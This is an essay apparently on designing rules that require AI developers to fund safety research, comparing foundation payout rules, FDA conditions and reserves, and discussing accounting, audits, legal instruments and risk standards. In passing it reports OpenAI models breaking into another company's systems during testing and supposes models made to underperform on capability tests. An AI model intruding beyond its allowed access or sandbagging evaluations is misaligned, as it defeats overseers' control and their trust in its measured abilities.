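Money for preventing a harm is useful only if researchers spend it before the harm happens. Suppose an AI developer puts $10 billion into an outside trust for safety research and leaves it there until the developer has built AGI. The trust would protect the money if the developer's share price fell or its board changed its mind. But if the danger arrived with AGI, the trust would not have paid for any research in time, even though the developer had met its funding requirement.

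A reserve could still help with later costs, such as compensating victims or defending against a dangerous system that has already spread. The coal bankruptcies are a reason to have someone other than the developer hold the reserve, and not to invest it in the developer's shares. A serious accident could make those shares collapse just when victims needed the money.

Unlike a reserve, a condition on permission to proceed can make a company start the research, because the company can't go ahead until it does. The regulator also doesn't have to guess the right budget. The FDA set Regeneron a target for enrolling patients and let the company decide how much to spend on reaching it. Because the FDA applies its requirements to every company that wants to sell a drug in the United States, a careful company has less to fear from a rival that skips the work. The main AI laws now in force require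 developers to follow safety procedures but don't make them start a particular piece of research before they can proceed.

The comparison with medicines has limits, though. The FDA and a drug company can agree on a trial's design, count its patients and estimate when it will end. Tests of an AI model's dangerous abilities can have similar milestones, but nobody knows which experiments, or how many, it would take to align systems much smarter than people. A regulator could require a developer to start alignment research but couldn't tell whether it was on course to succeed.

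Accelerated approval also means that some patients will take a drug before anyone knows whether it works. That risk can be reasonable when patients are seriously ill, doctors can watch for side effects and the FDA can stop sales. It would be much harder to justify for an AI system that could irreversibly harm people who never chose to use it. Requiring only that research be under way, as with a drug trial, would be too weak for such a system, so the developer would have to finish the essential research before release.

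The timing of the permission also matters. A drug company can't earn much from a drug it isn't allowed to sell, but an AI developer can use an unreleased model to write code and speed up its own research. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing in July 2026, so a condition that applied only to public release would have come too late to prevent it.

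## What a binding safety-spending rule for an AI developer would have to specify

A regulator can make a developer finish particular research before it trains or releases a model, but the developer still decides how much to spend on everything else. A spending rule would take away part of that choice. Legislators, donors, regulators and OpenAI itself have all drawn up rules or promises about spending, with very different terms:

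| Case | Base | Rate | Deadline | What counts | Enforcer | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundations | Investment assets | 5 percent a year | End of next year | Grants, running costs, charitable loans | Tax authority | 30 percent of shortfall, then 100 | Most pay slightly over 5 percent |
| Donor-advised funds | None | None | None | No rule | None | None | High average payout, many idle accounts |
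| University endowments | None | None | None | No rule | None | None | Usually spend 4 to 5 percent |
| Atlantic Philanthropies | All assets | 100 percent | Last grants in 2016 | Board's choice | Its own board | None | Closed in 2020 |
| Gates Foundation | All assets | 100 percent | End of 2045 | Board's choice | Its own board | None | Endowment still growing |
| OpenAI Foundation | Fixed sum | $25 billion | None | Health, AI resilience | None for the sum | None | About $1 billion reportedly approved in 2026 |
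| OpenAI's compute pledge | Compute secured by July 2023 | 20 percent | July 2027 | Alignment, later all safety | None | None | Team never got close to its share |
| Researchers' 2023 call | AI research budget | One third | None | Safety and ethical use | None | None | One developer estimates 6 percent of research compute |
| Windfall Clause | Enormous profits | 1 to 50 percent | When profits arrive | Broad public benefit | Courts | Contract remedies | Nothing due before the windfall |
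| Nuclear trusts | Clean-up cost | At least a set minimum | Plant's closing | Removing radioactive material | NRC | Ordered contributions | No shortfalls at 94 reactors |
| Coal self-bonds | Clean-up cost | Full cost | Before digging | Restoring land | Mining regulators | Claim on the operator | Bankrupt companies held 62 percent |
| Accelerated approval | No sum | None | Before approval | Starting a drug trial | FDA | No approval | Regeneron met one enrollment target within a year |

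Organizations mostly paid on time when an outsider could enforce a date. Atlantic paid on time without outside enforcement, but its founder was alive and wanted it to close. Coal operators had both a date and a regulator, but their guarantees still failed because regulators had accepted the operators' own promises to pay.

### The base

Take a developer that investors value at $300 billion and that spends $20 billion a year on research, including computing power. Five percent of its value, the foundations' rate, is $15 billion. Twenty percent of its research budget is $4 billion.

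A foundation can pay out 5 percent of its assets because it owns them. A company's market value belongs to its shareholders, so this developer would have to take the $15 billion from its revenue or raise it from investors. It could hand over new shares instead, but giving away 5 percent of the company every year would leave the original shareholders with only about 60 percent after ten years.

Now suppose investors' enthusiasm doubles the developer's value each year while its research budget grows by half:

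| Requirement | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Share of year 3 research budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of market value | $15 billion | $30 billion | $60 billion | 133 percent |
| 20 percent of the current research budget | $4 billion | $6 billion | $9 billion | 20 percent |
| 20 percent of the first year's research budget | $4 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion | 9 percent |

By the third year, the market-value rule requires the company to spend more than its whole research budget, even though a higher share price has brought in no cash. It would also make safety budgets swing with the market. Anthropic would have owed $88 billion at the close of its first day of trading and about $50 billion before the end of the month. With a frozen base, like the one in OpenAI's pledge, the required spending instead becomes a minor expense as the company grows.

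Revenue is easier to audit, arrives as cash and grows quickly. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May 2026 to $65 billion in July, according to Financial Times figures that Willison quotes. But under a revenue-based rule, a laboratory that trained a dangerous model in secret and didn't sell anything would owe nothing. Profit is a worse base than revenue because a company can eliminate its profit by spending more on chips.

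Current research spending is the best base for the required percentage, since it grows with the activity that creates the danger. The rule should apply the percentage separately to computing power and to the rest of the research budget, so that a safety team doesn't get chips without staff. It should also adjust for chip quality, since OpenAI's safety team reportedly got the oldest hardware. The rule should cover rented chips as well as owned ones. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the computing power that five large developers use, rather than own, because some of them rent much of it from cloud companies.

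A nonprofit shareholder such as the OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, owns its shares and can sell them gradually, so a spending requirement set as a percentage of assets, averaged over several years, suits it well.

The rule must also define which companies it covers. A framework Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research, according to Quartz (2026). The research spending threshold would cover a large laboratory with no customers.

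### How much, and at whose expense

Congress set the foundations' payout rate at a level it thought they could afford forever, so that rate is no guide to how much safety research AI needs. Proposals for developers range from 20 percent to a third, and nobody derived them from a measured risk. But in Gan's model, a regulator who commits to a constant share before learning how safety research works does almost as well as one who already knows, unless safety work also makes models more capable. Uncertainty about the right share is therefore a weak reason to delay choosing one. The examples that follow use 20 percent.

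A developer can free up computing power for safety by serving fewer customers or by doing less capability research, but only doing less research delays more powerful models. In Gan's baseline, half of computing power goes to capability research. Taking the extra computing power for safety from customers, mostly early on, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Cutting capability research as well reduces it by less than one additional percentage point.

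Cutting capability research becomes the cheaper option when that research uses more than about 64 percent of computing power. In one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that cutting capability research would be the cheaper option for that developer.

If a spending rule leaves this choice to the developer, it can't guarantee any slowdown. Dario Amodei now thinks that fully addressing the risks takes "not just investing in risk prevention" but also slower progress in capabilities, so that prevention can keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). A government that agreed with him would need to cap capability research as well as set a minimum for safety spending.

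### What counts as safety spending

Suppose the developer with the $20 billion research budget spends $1.2 billion of it, or 6 percent, on safety and must reach $4 billion. It also spends $3 billion training its models to follow instructions. If it moves the team that does this training into its safety division, its reported safety spending rises to $4.2 billion, or 21 percent, and it complies with the rule without running any new experiments.

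There is a case for counting the training that makes a model follow instructions as safety spending, since a powerful model that ignored them would be dangerous. But nobody would buy such a model, so the company would have paid for the training anyway.

Security is harder to classify. A thief who copies a model can run it without safeguards, so protecting the model makes the public safer, but it also protects the company's most valuable trade secret. Product moderation, such as filters that stop a chatbot from helping to make weapons, also prevents real harm, but its cost rises with the number of customers, and a growing company might meet much of its spending floor with filters alone. OpenAI's monitoring, which Constantin reported on, raises the same problem. Interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a model, is easier to count as safety spending because it has fewer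 immediate commercial uses, though a team that learns how a model works may also learn how to build a better one.

These choices can greatly change the safety share a company reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes an illustrative developer that uses 64 percent of its computing power for capability research, 4 percent for other research and 4 percent for classifiers that check for misuse. Most of the rest serves customers. If all the other research is safety research, the company could report a safety share of 4 percent of all computing power or 6 percent of research computing. If it also counted the classifiers as safety research, it could report 11 percent of research computing.

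A reasonable rule would require at least half of the minimum spending to go to research on alignment, control of AI systems, interpretability and dangerous abilities. Security, monitoring and filters could count toward the rest, at cost, but instruction training wouldn't count. A developer that changed a category would have to restate earlier years' spending using the new category. The company in the example would then have to show that it had also spent $4.2 billion the year before, so everyone could see that its spending hadn't changed.

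Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposed a tax credit for new spending. Companies would have received 25 percent of what they invested in AI security research and responsible development, but only if they spent more than in the previous year and published their findings, according to Axios (2025). A company that relabelled existing spending as safety work would earn the credit only once. But a company that alternated between high and low years could qualify every second year, and one that already spent heavily would earn no credit for maintaining that level.

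### Checking the accounts

Anthropic's 6 percent estimate shows that a developer can at least estimate how much of its research computing goes to safety. The same analysis put AI-driven research at about 12 percent of research computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). But the company classified the work itself, so the figures are not an audit.

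Dean and Larsen propose a fuller system. A developer would log every job on its chips, with the person responsible, the chip type, the hours used and, for research, the code and data. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about thirty projects chosen at random from those it says don't advance capabilities. An outside auditor would check the results. The company would put the disclosure in the safety framework that California law requires it to follow, and later in its financial filings, where false statements carry heavier penalties.

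Under their strict definitions, any work that improves capabilities counts as capability research, even if it also improves safety. That prevents most relabelling, but it could discourage useful research that does both. The remaining work isn't all safety research either, because a study of how customers use a chatbot, for example, might improve neither capabilities nor safety.

Dean and Larsen admit that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent with further measures. If that means 6 percent of a company's computing power, the error would be larger than the share for non-capability research in their example, so such an audit could check compliance with a 20 percent minimum but not a 5 percent one.

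Auditors also need a full inventory of chips. Lifland warns in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that a company can evade almost any limit by using computing power that auditors can't see. Hiding chips also reduces the amount of safety work that a percentage floor appears to require. Under a 20% floor, a developer with 100 units of research computing must devote 20 to safety, but if it hides 25 units, the requirement appears to be only 15.

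The AI Futures Project's main proposal relies on publication instead of classification, but it also offers an alternative for work a company wants to keep secret. Auditors would confirm that the work concerned safety, then estimate how much the company would gain by using the results to improve its own models. The regulator would adjust the floor to allow for that gain. The gain would be difficult to estimate, but this approach would let safety researchers use the newest models without publishing how those models work.

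### Dates, carryover and penalties

The floor should apply every year, and the developer should have to deliver at least a fifth of the year's amount each quarter. OpenAI's pledge had no such minimum.

Carryover rules need more care for AI developers than for foundations because computing power grows so fast. A developer that falls short by 5 percent of its research computing should owe 5 percent of the following year's, on top of the normal floor. If its computing power has doubled, it must deliver twice as much as it withheld, so it can't gain by waiting for chips to become plentiful. A surplus should carry forward for only one year, measured by the amount of computing power delivered.

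Phasing in the requirement would avoid some waste, but even a gradual rise in the percentage can strain the field. If the developer's safety share went from 6 to 12 to 20 percent while its research budget grew from $20 billion to $45 billion, as in the earlier example, safety spending would rise from $1.2 billion to $9 billion, a 7.5-fold increase within two years. A much slower ramp would give up the advantage that early research has in Gan's model.

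Some proposals would tie the floor to what models can do. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, by the pseudonymous ptd (2026), would require developers to devote 25 percent of compute to safety once models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and more after that. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The percentage comes from a rough comparison with nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30 percent of capital costs. ptd cites an estimate that AI will beat top human experts at nearly all mental work at a score of about 210, and concedes that 25 percent so close to that point is "obviously, not enough", but wants a commitment that companies might accept.

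Waiting for a score of 205 would still defer the spending. Progress might also be too fast for the money to help, and a developer could make a model underperform on the tests. A condition on the next large training run is harder to put off, because a developer that delays its safety work also delays its model. But Lifland points out that if a company only delays training runs, improvements in its methods accumulate and may produce a sudden jump when training resumes. The condition should therefore add to the yearly floor, not replace it.

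The foundation rule is a good starting point for a penalty. If the developer owed $4 billion and spent $3 billion, a similar rule could require it to pay the missing $1 billion to independent safety researchers and another $300 million to the government, and bar it from starting its next large training run until it had paid. The lost time would probably matter more than the $300 million to a company racing its competitors.

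### The legal instruments

The same terms could appear in several kinds of document. What happens to them later depends heavily on the drafting, but the usual position is roughly this:

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | Who can amend it | After a listing | After a change of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter clause | Shareholders and directors | Board and shareholders | Survives unless they rewrite it | A buyer with enough votes can remove it |
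| Agreement with an attorney general | The attorney general | Both parties | Usually survives | Survives if it binds successors |
| Contract with investors | The investors | The parties | Investors' special rights often end | Depends on its terms |
| Contract with customers | The customers | The parties | Survives until it expires | A buyer may inherit it |
| Money placed with an independent body | Its trustees | Depends on the trust's terms | Survives | Survives |
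| License condition | The regulator | The regulator | Survives | The new owner must meet it |
| Statute | A public agency and the courts | The legislature | Survives | Survives |

A developer could quickly adopt a charter clause that takes a large majority of votes to change. But most of the people entitled to enforce it would profit from the company's growth. Directors who try to restrain a company can also end up without support. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, report that nearly 670 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board fired Sam Altman. They propose that corporate law require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. Such a committee could check from inside the company that a spending floor is met, but it would still need an outsider to back it.

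An attorney general is an outsider with real power, but that power applied to OpenAI because of its charitable assets. An attorney general would have much less to bargain over with a developer that was never a charity. The agreement's effect also depends on how later attorneys general choose to use it.

Investors can be powerful enforcers. Fan and Nguyen explain that venture capital firms usually get seats on a startup's board and shares with special rights, which can include vetoes over major decisions. But investors can also waive a promise, and would be tempted to whenever safety spending threatened their returns. A government or large bank that buys AI services has a better motive to insist on safety spending, but it can only enforce its own contract, and it may not want to lose the product.

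Safety money is best protected from a developer's change of heart once the developer has irrevocably given it away. The recipient needs its own spending deadline, or the delay moves to another organization. It also needs access to unreleased models and shouldn't hold its wealth in the developer's shares. This arrangement protects only money already paid, so it works best when a separate instrument requires the developer to pay the recipient each quarter.

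A license condition or a statute can bind every large developer in a country, and a new owner can't vote to remove it. A license is better for stopping a training run, while a statute is harder for a sympathetic regulator to relax. Either could be hard to get through a legislature. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers legislation through June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed while modest ones that copied industry practice had passed. An initial floor near Anthropic's 6 percent would at least be based on one company's practice. The AI Futures Project recommends trying out a minimum of roughly 5 to 20 percent now, so that the accounting works before anyone needs a higher minimum.

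### Objections to a floor

Developers might treat the minimum as a maximum, but the evidence from foundations that this happens is weak, and a developer that now spends 6 percent would have to more than triple its share before a 20 percent minimum could hold it back. A permanent minimum of 5 percent would be a more serious mistake, because it could make current spending look sufficient.

A better objection is that the field might not be able to absorb the money, since good safety researchers are scarce. But the floor covers computing power as well as salaries, and some safety work needs a lot of computing power. A developer that can't use its full share could donate the remainder to outside laboratories, as the AI Futures Project suggests. AI systems may also do more of the work, though someone still has to judge whether their results are right. Letting the developer keep any leftover money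 would reward it for not hiring, so the rule should direct that money to training and new research groups, with a short deadline for spending it.

Rivals that the rule doesn't bind could gain an advantage. A statute would solve most of this problem among American companies. Without one, a developer can promise to meet the spending floor if its competitors do too, and say what proof of their compliance it would accept. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks developers' commitments, recommends this approach for costly measures. The companies do sometimes act together. *AISN #83* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia all signed the White House accord in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A common spending floor would be a natural addition, but it would cost the signatories much more than the accord does.

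An American rule would not bind China. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), Forethought estimates that the US has about nine times China's AI computing power. If American developers moved a fifth of all their computing power to safety, and that work did nothing for capabilities, the ratio would still be about seven to one. The margin would be much smaller if five equal American companies competed separately against a China that pooled its chips. Each would have 1.8 times China's total before the transfer and 1.4 times after it. The AI Futures Project says Chinese developers learn much from American models, so slower American progress would slow them too. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped entirely.

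The objection that spending measures effort rather than safety is correct. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that an OpenAI team reportedly rushed the safety tests of GPT-4o in 2024 to keep ahead of competitors. A spending floor would still count the money spent on rushed tests. A developer could pay for hundreds of mediocre experiments, pass every audit and learn very little.

### A required safety standard

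The alternative is to require a result and let the developer decide what to spend on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposes federal standards, with government examiners who would test models, inspect safety practices and judge whether a developer's framework is adequate. Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated AI research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and that governments need a larger role. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for legislation that combines risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development.

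A safety standard has a large advantage over a spending floor because, like the FDA's condition on approval, it lets the company set its own budget. The company then has a strong reason to choose research that works, and gains nothing by relabelling a product team as a safety team. A developer with a cheap, safe design can also spend less, which a spending floor would prevent.

But somebody has to measure the result. The AI Futures Project would prefer to have several independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government set a maximum. Its example is an average of about 1 percent a month across three companies, which would lower the total chance of an AI takeover from 75 percent to around 40 percent. The project admits that this is an enormous risk to permit. It also warns that companies would press assessors for favorable numbers and that a government could use such subjective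 judgments to punish a company it disliked. An auditor counting chip-hours would have less discretion to skew the result.

Standards and spending floors can cover different work. Assessors can test whether a current model helps people build weapons or escapes its safeguards, so a standard is the better tool for those dangers. No existing test shows whether a method will control systems much smarter than people. The AI Futures Project expects that a monthly risk limit would push companies to reduce immediate danger but might give them too little reason to do long-term alignment research. A developer could meet the limit by locking down its current model without learning how to align later ones. A spending floor should mainly target long-term alignment research, because that is the work a company can most easily put off without failing a test.
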